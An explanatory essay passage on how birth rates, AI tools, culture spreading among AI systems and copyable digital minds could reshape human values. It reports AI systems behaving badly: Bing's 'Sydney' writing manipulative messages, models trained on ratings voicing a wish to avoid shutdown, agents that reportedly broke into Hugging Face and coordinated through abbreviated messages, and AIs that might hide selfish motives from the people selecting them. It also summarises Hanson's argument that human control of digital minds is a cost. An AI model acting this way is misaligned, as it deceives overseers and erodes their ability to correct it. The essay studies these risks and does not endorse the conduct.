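The Amish descend from the Anabaptists, whom both Catholic and Protestant rulers executed in the sixteenth century. Their ancestors survived partly by moving to places that tolerated them, and the Amish grew in number in North America. Because the Amish refuse to fight, they still depend on other people to defend them.

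The Haredim depend on their neighbours in a similar way, and the arrangement is already under strain. In 2024 only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service, while other Israelis bore most of the burden of a long war. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports a projection that Haredim will make up 40% of those eligible for military service by 2050. Exempting a small minority adds little to the burden on everyone else, but at 40% there may not be enough other people to serve. A reader of Hanson calls it naive to extrapolate Amish growth beyond a few decades. The strongest reason to agree may be that a community's privileges become harder to sustain as it grows.

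### What AI might change

There is some evidence on how these communities respond to money, schools and the internet. Claims about how they would respond to AI are conjecture, and several of the likely effects would counteract each other.

Income that does not depend on work could help the Haredim more than most people, because they already have a use for the free time. The number of men in full-time religious study rose by 83% between 2013 and 2023. Cahaner and Malach think higher state support probably caused this and stopped the rise in men's employment. The extra support did not bring back families of seven or eight children, but families still needed women's wages. If payments replaced those wages too, women might train for less time, marry earlier and have more children. The Amish might refuse such payments, as they refuse Social Security. They would then need outsiders to keep buying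 what they make and grow, or enough land to support themselves.

The same income could make it easier to leave. A young man who leaves a Haredi community today may have no school-leaving qualifications, and someone who leaves the Amish may have only eight years of schooling. Both have to look for work when many jobs require more education. If nobody needed a job to live on, one of the main practical obstacles to leaving would disappear, though people who left would still lose family and friends.

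AI tutors could also either limit or increase children's exposure to outside norms. Some Haredi parents now choose state-supervised Haredi schools, whose share of Haredi primary pupils grew from 0.6% in 2014 to 7.8% in 2026. Regev and Miletzky think these parents want to widen their children's choice of jobs and avoid high fees. A tutor on a filtered device could teach mathematics and English at home, without outside teachers or classmates. Children might then gain skills without the contact that, in Denton and colleagues' model, helps small-family norms spread. If AI made those skills worthless in the job market, parents would have even less reason to seek them outside the community. But the tutor might also pass on norms that the community rejects, and rabbis or church members would find thousands of private conversations harder to check than a textbook.

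Personal devices are probably the greatest threat to retention. A chatbot that speaks Yiddish or Pennsylvania Dutch could let a teenager discuss doubts privately and describe life outside in detail. No one knows whether this would persuade many people to leave. Most young Haredim have stayed even as internet use has spread, which suggests that contact with the outside world alone doesn't break up a community. Retention could also fall a long way before either group shrank. A group with six children per couple grows as long as more than a third of the children stay. With four children per couple, more than half must stay, so persuasion would do far more damage if it also reduced family size.

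AI could also loosen the economic limit on a group's growth. According to the study that Tercatin reports, Israel's output could fall by 10% if Haredim do not integrate, because a smaller share of people would do well-paid work and pay high taxes. That loss would matter much less if machines produced most of the output and the state taxed the machines' owners. Automated military forces could also reduce the need for Haredi conscripts. A group could then become a large part of the population without taking over the work its neighbours now do.

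But if the state no longer needed anyone's labour, the Haredim would have to rely on votes and goodwill for their share of the income from AI. Their votes already matter, as the two main Haredi parties raised their combined share of the vote from 8.2% in 1992 to 14.1% in 2022. In a democracy that distributed AI income, a community with many children would receive more payments and have more say over how large those payments were. Other voters might respond by limiting payments per child. If elections stopped mattering, large families would bring no such advantage.

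### Centuries of births and decades of AI

Differences in birth rates change societies more slowly than AI developers expect AI to. If AI matched human thinking in virtually every domain within a decade, as leading laboratories predict, the 3 million people in the earlier example would have grown to about 4.2 million by then. Even if AI took fifty years to reach that level, they would number about 17 million, or less than 0.2% of a world population of ten billion. AI would have altered work, schooling and contact with outsiders long before large families changed humanity's average values.

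The longer-term forecast therefore depends on how these communities adapt within the next generation or two. An Amish congregation can take years to decide on a new device. This slow process worked well for cars and telephones, but it may work less well if a device changes substantially within months. Groups that ban a whole class of devices avoid this problem because they don't need to judge each new version, as long as they can still earn a living without them.

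The timing is different within a single country. Projections of the Haredi share of Israel's population in 2065 range from 18% to 32%, and most of the parents of that generation are already alive or will be born soon. Israel may have to decide how to share the income from AI when the fast-growing Haredi minority already has enough votes to influence the decision.

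## Language models: culture that AI systems produce and pass on

Books and telephones can bring outside ideas to an Amish or Haredi teenager, but people write the books and do the talking. A chatbot could also bring in outside ideas, but its words come from a language model, which learns patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to write new text. The model can therefore alter a custom or belief while passing it on. *Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that machines now take part in all three processes by which culture evolves.

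In the board game Go, a machine added to the variety of human culture. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. It had developed its style partly by playing against itself, and it estimated that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing its 37th move in the second game. As rated by a program stronger than any human, professional players' decisions had barely improved from 1950 until the match, but they improved sharply afterwards. Players also began making moves that differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's.

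Chatbots transmit culture when they explain, summarise and teach. Researchers have used them to help revive languages that few people still speak. But chatbots can also weaken such languages. A model has little text in them to learn from, so its corrections may replace local expressions with more common ones.

Recommender systems select culture by ranking what people see. The "who to follow" feature on X, formerly Twitter, mostly helped accounts that were already popular. People also select among models and their answers. Companies pay raters to compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer, and customers choose which product to use. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, add that the models people choose influence what they want from the next ones. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026)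 suggests that as people come to depend on AI, it may increasingly mediate between them and their culture at every stage.

### Better ideas that resemble each other

The best-measured effect so far is that people who use language models come up with more similar ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined 28 studies, and about half of the results came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows its estimates of the difference between people working with AI and people working alone, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores normally vary).

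| Outcome | Effect of using AI | 95% confidence interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of people's ideas | +0.27 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 12 studies, 2,798 people |
| Variety among people's ideas | −0.86 | −1.33 to −0.40 | 4 studies, 1,017 people |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI is higher than about 61% of unassisted scores for creativity, but lower than about 81% of unassisted scores for variety. The estimate for variety comes from only six results, which differ widely. Without the most extreme result, the effect shrinks to −0.66, which is still large.

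Ideas that AI produces by itself are also less varied than people's ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found this in all five datasets it examined, with effects from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. But *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most studies compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Most users do something in between, so the studies of people working with AI are more relevant, though there are only four.

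Language models may also change style and content by different amounts. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left its core content the same, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. People who write in a similar style can still disagree about religion, politics or how many children to have.

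Part of the loss of variety seems to come from people consulting the same model. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) had 419 people from the United States and the United Kingdom write essays. People who had help from one model wrote essays with more similar ideas than people who had none. People who had help from two models had ideas as varied as those of people working alone. However, the researchers used another language model to pick out the main ideas in each essay, and it may have missed some differences.

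Using several companies' models may not help if the models all push in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were given the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions. The models made larger changes, and all three moved the essays in a similar direction, towards a kind of text that none of the students had written.

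### Shifts in opinion

Some of those edits changed what the essay argued. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, returned a version in which the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Because people and models revised the same drafts, differences between the writers can't explain the result. It doesn't show how many students would have noticed and corrected the change.

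Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common among people who relied on it heavily. But participants chose how much to use it, and only 27 relied on it heavily, while 12 refused to let it write anything. People without a strong view may have been more willing to let the chatbot write, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind.

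Experiments on persuasion avoid this problem by randomly choosing who talks to the AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* reviews several in which politically biased AI shifted the opinions of people reading the news. It also cites Glickman and Sharot (2025), who found that small errors in an AI's judgments grew into larger biases as people kept working with it, and that people did not realise where the biases came from. The review cites Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) for the broader claim that AI can match human persuaders.

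Persuasion by language models doesn't necessarily reduce the variety of opinions. A model that persuaded each user of something different could leave society more divided. Opinions could converge if a few popular models pushed everyone the same way, and this could happen much faster than through differences in birth rates. The experiments mostly measure people's opinions soon after a conversation, so they provide little evidence about whether new opinions last, and even less about whether parents pass them on to their children.

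### When less variety slows progress

Less variety could also slow progress, as it did in the simulation by Zhong and colleagues described in the opening section. In that simulation, some people use no AI, some use it as a "complement" and only take its suggestions, and others use it as a "substitute" and let it produce most of the work.

After learning from the best performer, each person meets someone else at random and may copy that person's way of using AI. If the learner has skill zᵢ and the other person has skill zₖ, the chance of copying is

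1 / (1 + e^(−δ(zₖ − zᵢ)))

where δ measures how strongly people respond to a difference in skill. The chance is one half when they are equally skilled, and it approaches one as the other person's lead grows.

With a copying error of α and a spread of β, as in the opening section, the best result among N learners is expected to change each generation by

β(ln N + 0.58) − α

so a group makes progress only if ln N + 0.58 is greater than α/β. Small groups can lose skills because they have fewer chances of producing an exceptional learner. AI makes this more likely if it reduces spread by a larger proportion than it reduces error.

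Zhong and colleagues try several assumptions about the size of these reductions. The table applies the formulas to two of them, supposing that α is 3 and β is 1 without AI. The third and fourth columns are for a group of 1,000 in which everyone uses AI in the same way.

| Use of AI | α and β | Average skill, compared with the last generation's best | Change in the best skill per generation | Smallest group that makes progress |
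|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 1 | −2.4 | +4.5 | 12 |
| Complement, small loss of spread | 2.4 and 0.95 | −1.9 | +4.7 | 8 |
| Substitute, moderate loss | 1.5 and 0.5 | −1.2 | +2.2 | 12 |
| Complement, moderate loss | 2.4 and 0.5 | −2.1 | +1.3 | 69 |
| Substitute, severe loss | 2.1 and 0.25 | −2.0 | −0.2 | about 2,500 |

The second and third rows use one set of assumptions, and the last two use another. In both sets, the substitute produces a higher average and the complement produces better top performers. In the last row, the group gets worse at the skill over time. Zhong and colleagues use "cultural collapse" to mean either this kind of decline or progress that only slows down. Whether progress slows or reverses depends on the size of the group, how hard the skill is to copy and how much variety AI removes.

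Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups to test how strong the boundaries between groups must be for taking suggestions from AI to win out over letting it do the work. At the start, nobody in the first group used AI, 10% of the second took suggestions from it, and 10% of the third let it do the work. When 85% of encounters were within a person's own group, taking suggestions eventually spread to all three groups. In a further set of runs, it took over only when that share was above 90%. Strong boundaries matter because the second group needs enough time to benefit from its extra variety before its members start copying the third.

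Few communities are so separate, though the Amish may come close. The simulation may also overstate how well boundaries preserve variety. If every group consults the same chatbot, their ideas could converge even if their members never meet, leaving less variation between groups for selection to act on. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend building specialised models from different collections of text instead of a few general models from the same text.

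They acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested the older model theirs builds on. Their simulated people also learn only from other people, so their model leaves out AI discoveries that people copy, such as AlphaGo's. They expect AI to help most where there is a clear goal, as in a game or a well-defined scientific problem, and to do more harm where progress means finding new goals.

Science may be a real example of the same conflict. Abdulhai and colleagues cite work by Hao and others in which AI raised individual scientists' output and citations three- to fivefold, while the range of topics they studied shrank. A university that judges its staff by publications would encourage them to use AI even if science as a whole suffered. But the range of topics may also have shrunk for other reasons, such as more funding for a few popular fields.

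### Culture without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues predict that culture could become harmful to human interests. No experiment has shown this so far, though experiments have found less variety and changes in opinion. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human survival because it depended on people to pass it on. Recipes, currencies and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful practices could spread too, by exploiting fears or forcing people to take part, but a practice that destroyed its community lost the people who kept it going.

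AI weakens this limit if it can create culture, pass it on and choose what to pass on next. An idea could then spread because models easily learn and repeat it, regardless of how it affects people. Culture could also change faster. Societies took decades to become wary of junk email and addictive social media. AI could test thousands of versions of a message and find the most effective one before anyone learned to resist it.

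In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture thrives but loses influence. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who now have better tools for making and sharing their art but little power over the states they live in. In the severe outcome, AI systems sustain an ideology so harmful to people that it could not have survived with human followers alone.

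An early example from Kulveit and colleagues is "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. The chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote emotional and defensive messages about its identity, and sometimes wrote hostile or manipulative ones. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and companies then trained later models on text that included this material. The researchers report that a few lines of instructions can make other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney, and that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent this.

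The example shows how a pattern can pass from one model to another through human writing. It is weaker evidence that Sydney has an advantage of its own. Language models can imitate almost any well-known character, including Sherlock Holmes, from a few lines of instructions. They may also have learned to act like resentful machines from science fiction written long before 2023. A better test would train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about Sydney, and compare how often each behaves this way unprompted. So far, Sydney has done little damage, and people have been able to suppress it.

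A pattern can also spread between models without people reading and sharing it. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2026), who gave one model a preference and had it write unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on this text acquired the preference too, even after the researchers removed everything that seemed to refer to it. A person checking the lists could not have seen that they would pass on the preference.

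The same review discusses an incident in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents discovered one another, set up a message board and cooperated through abbreviated messages to do better on tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible. Practices can evidently spread among AI agents in ways their developers did not intend, though people found out in this case.

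### The Xhosa cattle-killing and the comparison with disease

*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, an essay by Jan Kulveit, illustrates the old limit on harmful beliefs with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman called Nongqawuse reported a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A disease was already killing the herds, which made the prophecy more believable. Many Xhosa refused to take part, but others slaughtered about 400,000 cattle, and around 40,000 people died in the famine that followed. The colonial government used the famine to take land and push survivors into working for settlers.

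Kulveit compares such a belief to a parasite that kills its host too quickly. A patient who infects two people a week for ten weeks infects 20 in total. A patient with a more aggressive disease who infects four people a week but dies after two weeks infects only eight. Selection can therefore favour the milder disease.

This limit largely disappears when a parasite lives mainly in another species. If 99 of every 100 new infections came from bats, a strain that immediately killed every human patient would lose only about 1% of its spread, so selection would do almost nothing to make it milder in people. Kulveit fears that if culture spread mainly among AI systems, selection could likewise do little to make it less harmful to people.

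The history only partly fits the comparison with disease. One reader points out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, so the belief disappeared while the people survived. The prophecy had also visibly failed, since the dead did not return and the cattle did not come. People can learn from such failures and abandon a harmful belief well before it kills everyone who holds it. AI might interfere with this learning by explaining away each failure, but that would be a different danger from the one in the comparison.

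The same reader objects that most ideas don't need the Xhosa to spread, yet haven't evolved to destroy them. Another reader asks why a culture carried by AI would be hostile to people instead of indifferent. These objections are fair, because removing a limit on harm does not create a reason to cause it. But indifference can still be dangerous if two groups want the same land. The settlers' beliefs about their right to Xhosa land did not depend on Xhosa believers, and those beliefs did the Xhosa great harm. The danger from AI would likewise depend on whether an idea that spread through machines also deprived people of something they needed.

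Kulveit expects people to adopt ideas that lead them to spend their own money and effort spreading those ideas through AI, such as the belief that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and deserve its resources. He thinks this is more likely than mass self-destruction. A reader replies that people would still have savings, police and elections, and that they already use their resources badly without AI. Kulveit had already addressed elections in his essay, where he writes that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. Political rights let people act on what they want but give them less protection against whatever influences their preferences.

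### People still choose the models

The comparison with disease is weakest at present because people decide which models exist. A company can retrain a model or switch it off, and customers can stop paying for it, whereas nobody decides which bats carry a virus. Microsoft, for example, had commercial reasons to get rid of Sydney. Most ideas that spread through AI today therefore also have to survive human selection, which will tend to remove anything users find frightening or plainly harmful.

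Human selection is less reliable when something harmful is also pleasant. Brinkmann and colleagues report that models tend to repeat users' stated opinions back to them, and that training on human ratings has led some to express stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Raters reward answers they like at the time and may never learn how those answers affect people over several years. Another reader of Kulveit's essay mentions users who had become attached to GPT-4o and fought to stop OpenAI from retiring it. They may simply have wanted to keep something they enjoyed, but their response shows that people may defend a model even when a more capable one is available.

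Companies also have a practical reason to keep human culture varied. Models trained repeatedly on AI-generated text lose rare expressions and ideas, a problem called model collapse, and fresh human writing may help prevent it. This reason would weaken if machines learned to maintain variety without human writing, which Brinkmann and colleagues think is possible.

A stronger protection is that machines depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. An idea that ruined its human followers would eventually lose the machines that spread it. By this reasoning, culture is unlikely to become entirely independent of human welfare while people still run the power stations and pay for the computing. Harmful culture could still do a great deal of damage first, as the cattle-killing did. This protection would weaken if AI agents earned money and paid for their own computing, because competition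 among the agents would then help decide which ideas survived.

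## Digital minds and artificial wombs: populations made without parents

An AI agent that earned its own money could spend some of it on running a second copy of itself. Each copy of a digital mind, whether an AI or an emulated brain, would need only hardware and electricity. Human populations grow more slowly because somebody has to bear each child and look after it for about twenty years. Artificial wombs could loosen the limit on human births, although the children would take just as long to grow up.

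Hanson has written about copyable minds for more than thirty years. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) argues that cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. His later book, *The Age of Em*, describes a society of emulated brains, which he calls "ems". Ems live mostly in virtual reality, think much faster than people and work most of the time. Most are copies that are deleted after finishing a short task. Brain emulation is a long way off, and a reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, points out that scientists can't yet capture the behaviour of a simple worm. But the economic argument also applies to any other AI that can do a person's job and is cheap to copy.

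### Copying until the wage equals the upkeep

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that wages fall to subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The economist Bryan Caplan, who disagrees with much of Hanson's book, writes on Econlib that this model has failed for biological people for centuries but would hold for minds that can be copied like software.

Suppose output Y depends on capital K and the number of workers L, with a standing for capital's share of income:

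Y = K^a × L^(1−a)

Human and digital workers count equally in L, as they do in Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017). In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output:

w = (1 − a)(K/L)^a

If a copy costs c a year to run, making another one pays as long as w is above c. Copying stops when the two are equal, which happens at

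L = K((1 − a)/c)^(1/a)

For example, suppose a is 0.5 and 100 people work with 40,000 units of capital. Each person earns 0.5 × √400, or 10 units a year. Then digital workers arrive, and each costs 1 unit a year to run.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 people | 100 people and 9,900 copies |
| Wage | 10 | 1 |
| Total output | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total income from capital | 1,000 | 10,000 |
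| Income of a worker who owns nothing | 10 | 1 |
| Income of a worker who owns 1% of the capital | 20 | 101 |

If a person needs 3 units a year for food and housing, people who live on wages can no longer support themselves, while people with an equal share of the capital are five times as rich. A 9% tax on income from capital would raise 900 units, enough to bring all 100 people back to their old income of 10.

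This works only if the payments go to people. If every copy had the same right to a payment, running copies would be profitable even when their wages didn't cover their upkeep. If the payment were half a unit per worker, copying would continue until there were 40,000 workers, each earning another half a unit in wages. The payments would use up all the income from capital, and each worker would still have only 1 unit. A state that gave digital minds equal rights to an income would therefore have to limit how many of them anyone could make.

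Hanson told Gizmodo that an em's wage has to cover the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two good ems to compete for the job. The training share shrinks with every copy. With 10,000 copies, a $1 million course adds $100 to the cost of each. An employer would need to educate only one mind to fill jobs that now take 10,000 graduates, and parents would have little reason to pay for the same course.

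He accepts that minimum-wage laws could keep wages higher. In the example, a minimum of 2 units would cut the number of workers to 2,500 and halve output, so a country with such a law would fall behind a rival with the same capital and no minimum wage.

### When wages might not fall

The example holds capital fixed. With 100 times as much capital, the same 10,000 workers would earn 10 units each again. Korinek and Stiglitz show that in the simplest case, investors build machine workers and ordinary capital in proportion, and the human wage stays the same, although human workers' share of total output shrinks towards zero. Wages might even rise for a time. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, computers at first do only a few jobs and make people more productive at the rest, and wages fall once computers do most jobs.

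The outcome depends on which resources people can't make more of. As machine workers multiply, they compete for land and other fixed resources. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, real wages then fall and the owners of those resources take the gains. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about the long run. It adds that in the short run machine workers may be quicker to copy than factories are to build, which would lower wages, though technical progress could offset this. The formula above is therefore most convincing if K stands for land and energy. It is uncertain how soon that limit would matter, since people currently use only about 0.1% of the solar energy that reaches the earth.

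In an exchange on Econlib, Caplan and Hanson agree that biological people would on average live well above subsistence, because they would own land, capital and large numbers of machines. People who own nothing could still be poor, and even owners might not stay rich. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people may be less patient than AIs, and that AIs could offer high prices for land because they would earn more from it. People might sell their land a little at a time until they had none. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider forbidding such sales, or paying people an income that rises with the price of land and energy.

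The human population could shrink without anyone starving, they write, if many people decided that they couldn't give children the space, education and prospects they wanted for them. In the worked example on the Industrial Revolution, a couple with enough unearned income had 4.2 children after wages collapsed. If competition with machines made each child's food and housing five times as expensive, the same couple would have one child.

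### What competition would favour among digital minds

A person who earns 10 units of income and needs 3 to live on can spend the rest on music, friends or children. A copy of a digital mind that earns 1 unit and needs all of it to pay for its hardware has nothing to spare. If it spent 5% of its working time on music, it could no longer pay for that hardware unless the music made it work better.

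The philosopher Nick Bostrom described where this could lead in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Much of what people value, such as humour, dancing, art and conversation, takes time and energy. He suggests it evolved partly because it lets people show off qualities that are hard to fake. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities by letting others inspect them, and jokes and dances would then lose this use. In one of his scenarios, minds do repetitive work and have no fun. In another, they hand over one mental function after another to specialised programs until nobody conscious is left, though the economy keeps growing.

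Such a change could begin well before wages reached subsistence. Hanson expects an economy of digital minds to double every few months or faster. Suppose 1% of the minds put all their spare income into making copies and double every three months, while the rest spend a tenth of that income on other things and grow a tenth more slowly. The first group would make up half the population after about 17 years. The earth has no room for that many doublings, but the shares could shift just as quickly in a crowded population with high turnover.

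Activities that make digital minds more productive would survive. Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams together, which suggests that getting on with colleagues would still be useful. Rest would survive too if tired minds made mistakes. Activities that people enjoy for their own sake are most at risk, and parenthood is an obvious candidate because a mind that can copy itself doesn't need to raise children to reproduce.

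Caplan makes a related criticism on Econlib (2016). Hanson bases many of his predictions about ems on the assumption that they would behave like typical people, yet he also says that employers would copy only a tiny number of carefully chosen people. Caplan asks why employers wouldn't choose humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, employers could remove much of ordinary human character at the start, without generations of competition.

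### Natural selection or breeding

Selection could also change how digital minds treat people. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects it to favour selfish AIs that care little about human interests. He compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught breaking it. The second has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and firms that use it will beat their rivals. He expects firms to check their AIs less as months pass without a mistake. Some developers may build kinder AIs, but Hendrycks thinks less scrupulous developers would outcompete them. The change could be quick, because several generations of AI might pass in a few minutes.

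The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that AI development so far looks more like breeding than evolution in the wild. AIs meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so do dogs, and many dog breeds are gentle because people kept aggressive dogs from breeding. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. AI is domesticated by this standard, since developers created GPT-5 and it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild.

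Boudry and Friederich add that commercial competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want safe flights, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. They admit that AI has more uses than an aeroplane and is harder to understand. Breeders also worked with organisms that were hard to understand, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, but their choices still shaped what they bred.

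The outcome depends first on who decides when to copy a digital mind. The wage formula is the same whether an owner makes copies and keeps the profit or a mind pays for its own copies. But minds copied by owners multiply by pleasing buyers, while minds that pay for their own copies multiply by earning money and keeping control of it. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the second case would be dangerous. They call it "going feral", the term for farm animals that escape and breed on their own.

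The people selecting AIs also have to notice harmful traits, and an AI that understood how they chose could hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would want to do this only if it were already selfish, and that selection could build up selfishness only if designers missed it for many consecutive generations. This is reassuring if a generation takes a year, but if it took minutes, many generations could pass between inspections.

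Buyers may also welcome a trait that harms somebody else. Airline passengers want safe planes because they could die in a crash, but a firm may profit from an AI that cheats its suppliers. Liability laws could make the firm pay if someone could trace the harm. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army could breed one to kill. And if wages fell as in the example, the buyers would mostly be people who owned capital, so the traits they selected would be weak evidence of what everyone else wanted.

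Boudry and Friederich also doubt that very intelligent AIs would submit to blind evolution, because such AIs could plan their own development. A single AI with no rivals might manage this. But among thousands of competitors, an AI that planned to keep its love of music would lose ground to those that did not, even if it understood what was happening. People may therefore be able to breed kind AIs as long as they control copying, but minds competing at subsistence could lose traits they would all rather keep.

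### Hanson's case for preferring digital minds

Hanson views this competition more favourably because he thinks human cultures now have too little of it. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether digital minds would suffer from the cultural drift he sees in modern societies. They might inherit the problem, because they would first get their norms from people.

He expects selection among cultures to be much stronger. Digital minds earning subsistence wages could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as people did several centuries ago, and badly adapted cultures would again disappear. He is unsure how varied cultures would be, because cheap communication and crowded cities would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might manage the change from biological to digital life in different ways. He sees no reason for norms within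 each culture to drift much faster or slower than ours, relative to the faster pace of everything else.

Hanson sees human control as an obstacle to digital minds curing cultural drift. If people kept digital minds in something like slavery, they could not form cultures of their own for selection to act on. Drift would continue for everyone, and a later revolt might go badly for people. Hanson calls this a neglected cost of AI safety efforts. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as people would have changed theirs anyway. He concludes that if digital minds might cure cultural drift, that seems a reason to prefer them.

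One reader doubts the first step because a virtual world could easily prevent poverty and especially disease. This is true of disease, but poverty is harder to prevent. Under the wage formula, poverty comes from the number of copies, so it would return whenever somebody could profit by making more copies.

A more basic objection is that adaptive norms need not be good ones. Stronger selection might not restore any norm that people miss. Hanson's main example of drift is falling birth rates, but selection among digital minds would favour a willingness to be copied, which requires neither marriage nor love of children. Selection would also work by ruining whole societies, and their members would suffer.

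Another reader of Overcoming Bias argues that life at subsistence does not benefit those who live it, however many of them there are. Hanson apparently replied that he was only using standard economics to predict what would happen. That is a fair answer to someone who dislikes a forecast, but it doesn't support a preference for digital minds, which needs an argument that their lives would go well.

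"If Uploads Come First", Robin Hanson's 1994 article, suggests that selection would favour uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short, so billions of poor minds might be glad to exist. Whether that would make their existence good depends on whether they would be conscious, and on how far to trust a love of life that selection produced because it kept workers working. Human love of life has a similar origin, so the origin alone isn't a reason to dismiss it. But if a copy would never have been made unless it accepted its conditions, its acceptance is weak evidence that those conditions are fair.

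### Governments that want more births

Some governments already use technology to increase their human populations, though none can yet create digital citizens. In *Techno-natalism*, Willy and Faria (2025) use the title term for policies that promote reproductive technology to reach population goals. They argue that population is a basic source of national power because it supplies workers, scientists and soldiers, and that countries that adopt the technology successfully will gain an advantage over those that don't.

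The main technology today is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in a womb. It accounts for 1–3% of births in most Western countries and up to 7% in Denmark. In Israel the share rose from 1.7% in 1995 to 5.8% in 2021. Israel pays for IVF partly to keep a secure Jewish majority. In 2024 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a plan to fight infertility as part of the country's "demographic rearmament", and China's government called for wider insurance cover for fertility treatment. Germany, which drew a different lesson from the Holocaust than Israel did, rejects nationalistic birth policies and limits how many embryos doctors may create.

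Assisted reproduction adds too few people to reverse the fall in births. Willy and Faria cite a projection in which annual births through assisted reproduction rise by 30,000 each year. This would add 394 million people by 2100, about 3.5% of the world's population. If annual births stayed at 400,000, it would add 157 million.

The argument about national power also depends on people remaining useful to the state. One American study they cite estimated that public spending on IVF returns seven times its cost in taxes and other fiscal gains over the child's lifetime. If AI eliminated most wages before the child grew up, that return would shrink, as the return on schooling did in the earlier tax example. Work by Acemoglu and his co-authors suggests that even today, fewer births need not mean a smaller economy.

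IVF preserves the tie between parents and children, since the parents usually want a child badly and raise it themselves. Willy and Faria expect the technology to most benefit communities that already value large families, such as Orthodox Jews, whose religious authorities have generally supported it. IVF may therefore strengthen the kind of growth seen among the Haredim.

### Artificial wombs and eggs made from other cells

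Two further technologies could weaken the tie between population growth and parenthood. An artificial womb would bring a fetus to term outside anyone's body. In vitro gametogenesis would turn skin or blood cells into eggs or sperm. Together they would let someone produce children from easily collected cells, without egg donors or pregnant women.

Willy and Faria wrote that scientists had only partly succeeded in making human eggs and sperm, and that it was unclear whether artificial wombs would ever work. Research on artificial wombs has grown out of incubators for very premature babies. In 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, and by 2023 American regulators were considering trials with babies. Such devices take over late in pregnancy, so they don't replace the first half.

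Laboratory-made eggs seem somewhat closer. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown in the laboratory. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. Fewer than a tenth of the eggs it fertilised developed for about six days, and the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. This method still needs an egg donor, and the team did not try to produce a pregnancy.

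Even a perfect artificial womb would replace only the nine months of pregnancy, while raising a child takes about eighteen years. If people have few children because housing and education are expensive and parenting takes so much time, easier pregnancy will not change their minds. Machines may not help much with raising children either, since the AI researchers in the survey that Adserà cites did not expect them to take over most care within ten years. A government that wanted many more births than parents did would have to find other people or machines to raise the children.

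Romania's communist government banned most abortions in 1966, and fertility almost doubled within a year before women found ways around the ban. Many children whose parents could not or would not keep them grew up in state institutions, where neglect harmed their development. Better institutions might avoid this harm, but the government sought to raise births without providing adequate care for the children.

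### Children who inherit no parents' values

Willy and Faria do not discuss children raised by a state, so what follows is conjecture. In every society described so far, people who wanted more children had more influence on the next generation, because children partly take after the adults who raise them. If a state organised births, it would remove this effect for some of the population. The number of these children would depend on a ministry's budget, and their values would depend on whoever designed the nurseries and schools.

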